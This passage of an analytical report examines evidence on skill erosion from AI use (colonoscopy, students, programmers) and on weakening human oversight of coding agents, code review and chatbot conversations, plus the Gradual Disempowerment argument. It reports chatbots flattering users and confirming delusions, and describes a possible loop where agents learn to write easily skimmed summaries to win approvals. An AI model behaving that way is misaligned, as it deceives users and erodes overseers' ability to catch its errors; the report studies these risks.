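Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. But the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a final rate from about 23% to 31%, so their rate could have fallen by five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

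The Norwegian study also addressed a slightly different question, because its doctors had stopped using AI. When the Polish doctors' unaided rate fell, they were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss might appear while doctors are using AI and fade after they stop. The experienced doctors in their study also got no benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

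The longest study is more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. It compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. In the rooms without AI, the doctors who had detected the most adenomas before AI was introduced kept improving. The others neither improved nor declined.

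If those doctors had been losing skill at the clinic's rate of 0.25 points a month, a fitted trend would have had roughly a three in four chance of revealing it, using the same formula as for the clinic. The Japanese result is therefore evidence against a steady loss of that size. However, it comes from one hospital, and doctors can improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which might hide some loss. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the findings but noted that the research team included developers of the AI system.

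*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter by Henry and East, pointed out a more troubling result in the same data, that doctors found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. Henry and East suspect that the AI draws attention to tiny growths at the expense of dangerous ones, which would be a case of displacement. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers counted 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They answered that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for a detection aid to make much difference, and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. Their reply is plausible, but the adenoma detection rate can't settle the matter, because it counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one.

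The largest study, reported in Calafiore (2026), *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 facilities that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. This is good evidence that AI raises the recorded rate, and it makes the Polish fall in the overall rate look unusual. But the invented clinic already records this rate, and the study, at least as Calafiore reports it, did not test how doctors who had used the AI performed without it. An editorial published with the study warned that the devices could hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone took them away.

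### Students and programmers

Experiments on learning distinguish more clearly between assisted and unaided results. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomized experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Some practised with a chatbot that would give them answers. Others used a tutor, built on the same kind of AI, that guided them with hints. A control group practised without AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

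| Compared with the control group | Practice score | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A school that looked only at practice scores would have bought either tool. Buying the chatbot would have been a mistake, and even the tutor, despite very high practice scores, left students no better at mathematics than ordinary practice did. The experiment had only four 90-minute sessions, according to *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a modelling paper, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of AI use.

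Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial with 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Half of them had an AI assistant. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the higher score, though some papers call it "17% lower". The AI group did especially badly on questions that asked them to diagnose errors in code.

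Such work is usually measured by whether people finish the task and how fast. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the AI group did not finish significantly faster and that the lowest quiz scores came from people who had delegated the work to the AI. The trial's main weakness is that it was small and short, with 52 people, one task and one quiz. It also tested whether engineers had learned something new, so it does not show that they lost anything they already knew. The result is a little more credible because Anthropic, which sells an AI coding assistant, had no commercial reason to want it.

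*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) also examined memory, in a small study where 26 programming students wrote code without AI and 29 wrote it with AI. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the group without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the AI group. In a later quiz, the share who could not recall any line was still 4% in the group without AI but had risen from 24% to 41% in the AI group. However, the students without AI worked for nearly twice as long on one task, which might explain much of the difference. Recalling a line of code is also a poor test of understanding a program.

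Other trials found that AI helped people learn. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, includes a trial in which 187 dental students spent a week learning operative skills from videos. Those who also had ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a later unaided test in virtual reality, a large difference.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports both gains and losses in unaided performance after AI use. In a supervised trial with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who benefited had mostly asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI lowered later unaided performance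 by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

The participants chose how to use the AI, so their results don't establish that asking it for explanations helps people learn or that asking it for answers harms them. A keen learner may both ask for explanations and do better in a test anyway. The school experiment is stronger evidence on this point because the researchers decided which students got the chatbot and which got the tutor.

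*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study, shows how far AI-assisted scores can overstate unaided skill. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who used the AI scored 0.22 correct answers a minute higher in the middle phase than in the final one, while those who declined it scored 0.15 lower. In the final phase, the AI users gave 3.42 correct answers a minute and the others 3.86, though people who were worse at the puzzles may have been more inclined to ask for help.

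### Cancer specialists and accountants

The study that comes closest to describing slow erosion relies on what people said about themselves. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of staff at a North American hospital system that had begun to use AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. The 42 participants included doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who work out how to aim the radiation. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked.

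By the hospital's measures, staff planned treatments 15% faster, the plans were slightly better, and people reported more confidence. But one dosimetrist who used to prepare three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. She made no errors, so error records would not have shown the change. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting", and explained that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan.

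By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI during a workshop, they managed it but took longer than they used to.

That informal exercise is the only unaided test in the study's findings on skill, and the paper gives no before or after times for it. People can be wrong about how fast they once were, and staff who feared that AI would replace them may have been quick to see signs of decline. Partway through the year, the researchers also added a feature that showed who had made which decision and why, so the later months do not show the effect of the AI alone. A smaller problem is that the paper quotes a physicist labelled P14, though its table lists only twelve. Ehsan and colleagues describe in detail how people might lose a skill without any warning in the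 figures, but they do not establish how much skill anyone lost.

In an older example, which did not involve AI, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. Lenharo reports that when the system was taken away, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The accounts had presumably come out on time for most of those years, so the ordinary measures would not have revealed a problem. Losing the system served as an unplanned test of what the accountants could do unaided. However, this was a single case, with no earlier test and no similar group of accountants who had kept working by hand. It can show that the accountants lacked the skills by the end, but not how quickly they had lost them.

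### Support staff who kept what they had learned

A study of customer-support agents used interruptions in the same way and found the opposite. The researchers examined records from 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and new and less skilled agents improved the most.

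Tsipursky reports that agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it was unavailable. Newer agents had also begun to communicate more like the company's best agents. The clinic's doctors might benefit similarly.

The study covers one firm, and outages do not happen at random. An assistant might fail on unusually busy days, for instance, which would affect how many problems agents resolve. A suggested reply is easier to learn from than an answer to a homework problem, because the agent reads it, decides whether to send it, and sees within a minute how the customer reacts. Tsipursky offers this as a possible reason for the difference between the agents and the mathematics students, but none of the studies tested it.

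### Slow loss and one-off differences

Most of these studies compare two groups once, or one group before and after. A student who scores 17% lower than another student may have learned less without forgetting anything. To show slow erosion, researchers have to test the same AI users several times without AI, and compare them with similar people who do not use it. The table shows how closely the main studies match this design.

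| People studied | Tests without AI | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics students | One exam | Four practice sessions | Lower with the chatbot, no difference with the tutor |
| Anthropic's engineers | One quiz | One session | Lower with AI |
| Polish doctors (Budzyń and colleagues) | Before and after adoption | Six months | Fell by 6.0 points |
| Norwegian doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | Before adoption and after withdrawal | About 10 months for experienced doctors and 17 for the others | No significant change |
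| Japanese doctors (Okumura and colleagues) | Throughout | Three years | No decline |
| Accountants | When the software was withdrawn | More than ten years | Had forgotten several tasks |

Even the Polish fall looks too quick to be slow erosion. If the doctors' detection rate had declined steadily from the day the AI arrived, an average of 22.4% over the next three months would put it below 20% by the end. A quick drop that levelled off is more plausible. These doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within weeks what an adenoma looks like, but they may have stopped looking as hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused without it.

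That would be a loss of effort more than of skill, and effort can recover as quickly as it fell. This explanation would fit the Norwegian finding that doctors were no worse once they had stopped using AI altogether. While the loss lasts, the distinction makes little difference to patients, because their adenomas are still missed. But a six-point drop within three months is much easier to detect through monitoring than the clinic's gradual decline.

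*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues of how well people judge whether claims are true. Talking to the AI helped participants at the time, but their accuracy on new claims, measured straight after they used it, fell over the four weeks. The study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder claims could have caused the decline. The same paper cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) that found neither a later loss of skill nor any lasting benefit. The survey in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* covers a longer period but did not test skill.

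Aviation has a longer record. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls it the best-established case of skill loss and describes the medical evidence as contested. The paper cites Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

### When a lost skill still matters

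Some skills may lapse without doing much harm. The usual example is finding the way without satellite navigation. *The enrichment paradox* cites a three-year study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which greater use of satellite navigation correlated with worse spatial memory (−0.68). The correlation does not show that satellite navigation caused the loss. Even if it did, many drivers would keep using it because it seldom fails, they know at once when it has, and they can ask someone for directions.

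The same may be true of much that people hand over to AI. Keeping up an old skill takes time that could go to learning a new one, and the support agents show that people can gain skills from AI as well as lose them. Anyone who calls a lapsed skill a harm has to say what it was still needed for. People may still need it to replace the AI when it is unavailable, or to check the AI while it is running.

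If doctors' unaided skill matters only when they have to replace the AI, the clinic loses little when that skill declines. Suppose the doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen to 22% and the AI is off for 100 of 10,000 examinations. Compared with a clinic that never had AI, the doctors find lesions in 594 more patients during the 9,900 examinations with the AI, and in 6 fewer during the other 100. At these rates, the clinic finds lesions in more patients overall as long as the AI is off for less than half of all examinations.

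A long outage changes this. If the supplier went bankrupt or a regulator recalled the tool, doctors would have to do every examination unaided, with reduced skill until they regained it. Other clinics could help by taking patients or lending staff, but not if they had relied on the same tool and lost the same skill.

The value of checking the AI is harder to measure because nobody records the errors that get through. A likely example in colonoscopy is missed sessile serrated lesions, growths that can also lead to cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. In the large American study, the AI devices made no difference to how often doctors found them. In a letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov argued that doctors who wait for the AI's marks may stop searching systematically and miss lesions that it does not mark. They cited an experiment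 in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was helping. The Polish study left sessile serrated lesions out of its detection rate. The Polish researchers agreed that the loss might be larger with them included, but nobody has yet tested this.

Checking a machine's work sometimes takes a different skill from the one the machine has taken over. A shopper can use a calculator for years and still notice that three items at £4 cannot come to £120. A driver following a satnav can still see that the road ahead ends in a river. In such cases people can lose the original skill and keep enough judgement to catch a serious error. The pilots and engineers, however, needed to be able to diagnose faults to check the machine's work, and the pilots lost that skill while the engineers using AI failed to learn it.

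How soon people discover an error also matters. A lost driver finds out within minutes, but a patient with a missed lesion may feel well for years.

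## Evidence on trust and human control

People can stop checking an AI's work even when they still have the skill to do it. Software can record every approval, but the log does not show whether a fall in checking reflects weakening oversight or justified confidence in the AI.

### How people supervise coding agents

Most measurements of supervision come from software, where AI agents write code and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, which at that time asked permission before each action unless the user switched on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it approve everything in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with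 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per 100 turns is weaker evidence than it looks. A turn with automatic approval can contain many more actions, and if it contained three times as many, interruptions per action would have fallen. Some interruptions also have little to do with checking, such as the 17% made when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, since users who were disappointed by the agent had less reason to keep using it.

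Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This pattern is consistent with justified confidence, but the success rate does not measure whether the staff would still have noticed a failure.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50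 or more requests.

Confidence in the AI can't justify approving a plainly dangerous command, so most of these testers were probably reading carelessly or not at all. Real programmers may do better, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at stake. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces these approval requests with an automated check. The decline happened within single sessions, so it looks more like fatigue, which a break might cure, than a loss over months. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

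### Code review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company for 28 months. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. The company met the goal in ten months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them.

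| Share of pull requests | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages overstate how much reviewers' effort fell, because the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, and that about nine times as many went through with no human review. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month and silently approved twice as many. The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which rose with the extra code and didn't show that each pull request was getting less review.

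It is harder to say whether the lost review mattered. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share that reviewers accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as roughly flat. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss a defect that takes a year to surface, and they do not track whether anyone at the company still understands the code. Part of the change was also deliberate, since late in the study the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Managers chose this reduction in checking, so it was not a lapse of attention, but it also leaves the company with code that nobody has read.

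Other studies seem to contradict this one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments than those from humans, though developers merged them faster. Even at He's company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

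These comparisons between AI and human code can't reveal a decline that affects both. An overloaded reviewer has less time for everything in her queue. At He's company, an AI-written pull request was as likely to get a human review as any other that month, so a manager who checked only whether AI code got its fair share of attention would have seen no problem at any point. A collection of review conversations also leaves out any change that nobody discussed.

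The companies that build the most capable models have gone furthest in relying on AI to write code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore, and an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to". These are individual remarks, and colleagues who read every line have less reason to post about it. The paper also found that in leading open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer review comments per line as the volume of code increased. Comments were far rarer still on code from fleets of automated accounts.

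OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much research their AI systems do, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures what staff understand. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of its research and development. Under its definition, a person must supervise such work, correct its course and approve the result, but need not be able to explain it. The closest thing to a measure of understanding is how often staff intervene, which does not distinguish an engineer who has found a mistake from one who keeps asking for another attempt until the program runs.

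### Telling carelessness from confidence

Reviewers whose trust in the AI is justified should still slow down for complicated changes and ask more questions when a mistake would be expensive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests recording whether they do both, along with how often they disagree with the AI. If reviews of complex work are as short as reviews of simple work, reviewers are probably paying less attention. A falling rate of disagreement is harder to interpret, because it would also fall if the AI improved.

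Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because whoever plants them knows the right answer. As with skill, showing erosion would require testing the same reviewers repeatedly over many months, with a comparison group. None of the studies above did this. Anthropic's experiment included a planted error but did not run for months, and the months of data from He's company include no planted errors.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train their agents to get more of them. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents would learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review less likely. Approval rates would then rise as oversight got worse. The paper does not measure whether this happens.

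The same paper considers the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. It replies that a search engine returns documents the user can evaluate at leisure, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must authorize as it works. This makes supervision harder to learn, but not impossible. The experienced users who interrupt Claude Code more often may be learning to supervise it.

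### Handing judgement to a chatbot

Outside work, people rarely have a formal duty to check an AI, but they can still let it decide things for them. *Who's in Charge?* looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study counts the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if the person needed that skill to see the facts accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values.

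A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so the study mostly measured a conversation's potential to disempower the user. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest for this potential, from none to severe. The study also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

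| Kind of distortion | A severe case | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

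Severe cases of each kind were rarer than one in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in below 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

At 100 million conversations a day, a 0.076% rate of severe belief distortion would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. The study could not link conversations by the same person, so it could not show how these are distributed among users. If they occurred at random, someone who has three conversations a day, or about 1,100 a year, could expect nearly one a year. If they are concentrated among a few people in crisis, most users will never have one, and those few may have one every day. Concentration seems more likely, because the potential for distortion was higher among users who showed signs of distress or dependence, but only a study that followed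 people over time could settle the question.

Rates this low also depend heavily on the AI rater's accuracy. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test with only four levels. If it wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Other errors lowered the count, because the screening step missed more than a tenth of the relevant conversations and users who come to regret a decision may never return to tell the chatbot.

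The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over that year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, which a new model alone would not explain. People had more conversations on risky subjects, and the rate also rose within those subjects. The mix of people who gave ratings may have changed too. As a model makes fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users will rate it to complain about them, so troubling conversations will make up a larger share of those rated. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell again.

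The finding most relevant to monitoring is that users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to the average conversation. This held for all three kinds of distortion. Approval was also above average when there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that a user had acted or judged against their own values. Users apparently marked Claude down for harm they recognised, but not for harm that had misled them. Part of this pattern comes from the method, because the researchers treated regret as one sign of distorted actions, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the rest of it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

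Training a model directly on such ratings would risk rewarding the problem, as OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings may have done with GPT-4o. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training in place of human raters. This one had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, generated up to 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. On these artificial prompts, its choices were disempowering about as often as answers picked without it.

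### Trust in AI and trust in people

Trust in an AI and trust in other people can move in opposite directions. A tenant has good reason to doubt a chatbot that is often wrong, but not a landlord who still sends a plumber when one is needed.

Experimental evidence suggests that people trust AI for poor reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. It also cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that chatbots side with users more often than human judges do, and that people prefer and trust the more flattering ones. In the same experiments, talking to a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict with another person. That result connects excessive trust in AI with damage to a human relationship, but it covers only what people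 were willing to do after using the chatbot, not what happened to their friendships.

The Claude conversations suggest how such damage might happen. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. In conversations about relationships, it sometimes called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. These verdicts could help someone leave an abusive home or destroy trust that a partner deserved, depending on whether they were right, which the transcripts do not show.

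Among 3,850 conversations with signs of moderate or severe reliance on Claude, about a quarter came from users whose human support had collapsed because friends and family were absent, estranged or rejected. Each conversation is a single snapshot, so the data can't show whether chatbots draw these people away from others or people who are already alone turn to chatbots. Randomized trials can separate cause from effect, and *Who's in Charge?* cites two from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, on the psychological effects of continued use. Neither found a lasting benefit to well-being, but that doesn't show that users lost trust in other people.

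None of this work tracks whether people trust their neighbours, doctors or courts less than they used to. To measure that, researchers would have to survey the same people for years, record how much they used AI, and account for scandals, elections and everything else that affects trust. They would also need to know how much the doctors and courts deserved that trust.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

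Jan Kulveit and five co-authors extended the worry about human control to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because of votes and consumer choice, but also because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a government that neglects them grows poorer and weaker. Culture also passes through human minds, so ideas that people can't live with tend to die out.

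AI could remove institutions' dependence on people one job at a time. Each replacement would make sense to whoever made it, because the AI was cheaper or better, and anyone who held back would fall behind competitors. As institutions came to need people less, people would lose leverage over them, even if they kept every formal right. Losses in one area would make losses in another harder to resist. For example, companies that earned their money without workers could lobby governments that no longer relied on taxes from wages, while AI systems wrote much of what voters read. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose the ability to steer their own societies without any AI ever trying to seize power.

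Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on the paper that this is implausible if developers can cheaply make each AI do what its user intends. People could then have their own AI systems to look after their interests, and these would presumably warn them that they were losing influence and help them respond. He was more worried that a small group of people might use AI to take power.

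Kulveit answered objections of this type in his essay *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), complaining that people keep moving the difficulty somewhere else. When asked how citizens will have influence in an economy that does not need them, people say that the state will redistribute the wealth. If they are then asked why the state will still listen to citizens, they point to culture or to helpful AI. Each answer assumes that some other institution has stayed responsive, which is the assumption in doubt.

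The case of the twenty hospitals partly supports Kulveit. Every hospital knew all the figures and still adopted the AI, because holding back alone would only have made its position worse. Loyal AI advisers would have advised each hospital to do the same. But a binding rule could free the hospitals from this pressure, and AI advisers might make such rules much easier to negotiate and enforce. Greenblatt's objection is therefore strong only if such agreements can be reached and can survive competition.

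The historical evidence is mixed. Industrial machines replaced much human labour in the same centuries that ordinary people won the vote. Defenders of the argument can reply that those machines still needed people to run them, and that AI may not. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and some of them are notably unresponsive. Norway's government has remained responsive, which suggests that a state with strong democratic institutions can stop depending on its people's taxes and still serve them. But Norway still needs its citizens for almost everything else, so it tests only the part of the argument about taxes.

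The argument goes far beyond the measurements above. A company that reviews a smaller share of its code has decided how to spend its engineers' time, and its managers can reverse that decision next month. The Claude study covers individuals, one conversation at a time. It is also not an independent check on the theory, because two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. More direct evidence would be a government or company that began to serve people worse because it needed them less.

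*Who's in Charge?* does propose a link between distortion in individual conversations and loss of control across society. Before AI systems compete with people directly, teams of people and AI will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their human members have handed over their judgement, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody on the team holds. But the paper also says that societies could lose control in the way Kulveit describes whether or not individual conversations are distorted. The low rate of severe cases is therefore weak evidence that society as a whole will keep control, and a high rate would not have shown that Kulveit was right.

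## Ways to detect slow erosion and act on it, and their limits

The clinic could fix every step where its monitoring fails. It could test its doctors without the AI, compare the results with a baseline recorded before it adopted the AI, and decide in advance how large a decline would require someone to act. The table lists a remedy for each failure.

| What goes wrong | Remedy | How the remedy can fail |
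|---|---|---|
| No indicator tracks the good | Regular tests with the AI off | Staff prepare for the test, or managers cut it to save money |
| The baseline moves, or nobody recorded one | A measurement before adoption, kept as a fixed baseline | The work changes so much that the old figure no longer compares |
| Other changes hide or imitate the loss | A long-running holdout group | Members of the group start using the AI |
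| Nothing obliges anyone to decide | A trigger set on the total loss since adoption | Managers set the limit too loosely, or raise it when the figures approach it |
| The AI stays in use by default | An approval that expires unless someone renews it | Renewal becomes a formality |
| Nobody answers for the total | A named owner who can restrict the AI | The owner bears only a small part of the loss |

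The remedies depend on one another. If the clinic tests its doctors but sets no trigger, its managers can ignore the result. They also can't set a trigger on total loss without a fixed baseline. Testing costs money, and at the clinic it can lead to missed diagnoses.

### Google's experiments on advertising

Google measured a slow change in its users that its ordinary tests had missed, and acted on it. Companies usually judge a new product version with an A/B test, in which two randomly chosen groups see the old and new versions. A search page with more ads earns more money at once. But people who see many poor ads gradually learn to ignore them, a habit known as ad blindness, and a test that ends after a week or two records the extra revenue before most of that habit has formed.

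Running the test for longer isn't enough, because the immediate effect of the extra ads is much larger than the learned one and shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way to isolate the learned effect. After one group had seen the new version for months, Google showed both groups identical pages, so any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had grown used to. The clinic could likewise switch the AI off for a month and compare doctors who had used it every day with similar doctors who had not.

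This design gives no results until the end, so Google added another group, drawn afresh each day from people who normally saw the old version. Both groups saw the same ads on any given day, but only the long-term group had time to get used to them. By comparing the two, Google could follow the habit as it formed. Across ten changes to the ads, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

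*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more or less willing to click on ads depending on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked. The studies usually lasted about three months. Based on them, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and it reports that both users and the business benefited.

Google reported this success itself, and it had an unusually good reason to look for slow erosion, because it loses money when people ignore ads. An employer has much less reason to run a three-month experiment if its doctors take their weaker skills to another hospital.

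### How often short tests mislead

Short tests may lead to the right decision most of the time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could find no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

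The known exceptions often involve quality. In two of them, the lower-quality version of the product did better at first but worse later. Facebook removed some of the filters that kept clickbait and similar material out of the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users. After a month the group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more than the comparison group after three months.

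Effects can also keep growing without changing direction. Workshop participants said that when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows a curve like Google's, a one-week test shows about 15% of the final effect and a three-month test about 88%.

The reassuring figures cover two months, a short time compared with the clinic's two years. The long experiments are also not a fair sample, because companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large and to reserve long ones for their most important changes. Nearly all the outcomes are activity or revenue, which platforms already record. A test can give the same result at two weeks and two months for how much people watch, without measuring whether they still know how to choose a film.

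Long experiments require the company to maintain the old version and withhold a possibly better one from the holdout group. The product also keeps changing, so after two years the company is comparing the old version with a series of new ones. These changes matter less for the clinic, which mainly wants to know what happens to doctors who use any such AI. A holdout group of doctors would also preserve some of the skill it measures, since its members could retrain the others.

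### The clinic's audit

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether its doctors' unaided rate has fallen by 3 points, from 28% to 25%. It knows the 28% from years of records. The number of unaided procedures it needs is

n = [ (1.96 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 1.28 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the rate it wants to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting apparent rises as well as falls, and the 1.28 gives 90% power. With 0.28 and 0.25, n comes to about 2,300.

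If the AI adds 6 percentage points to the detection rate, about 138 of those 2,300 patients would go without a finding they would have had with the AI on. If the detection rate without AI has fallen to 25%, the AI now adds 9 points and that number rises to about 207.

The clinic could instead test its doctors on recordings. It learns little about their skill from most live examinations, because most patients have no lesion, but it can choose recordings that it knows contain one. If 40% of patients have a lesion, a doctor who detects one in 28% of patients is finding 70% of the lesions, and a doctor who detects one in 25% is finding 62.5%. To detect that fall, the clinic would need about 410 viewings of recordings with a lesion, mixed with perhaps as many without one so that the doctors can't just guess.

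| Test | Size | Patients without a finding, if the AI adds 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Live, 3-point fall, starting rate known | 2,300 procedures | 138 |
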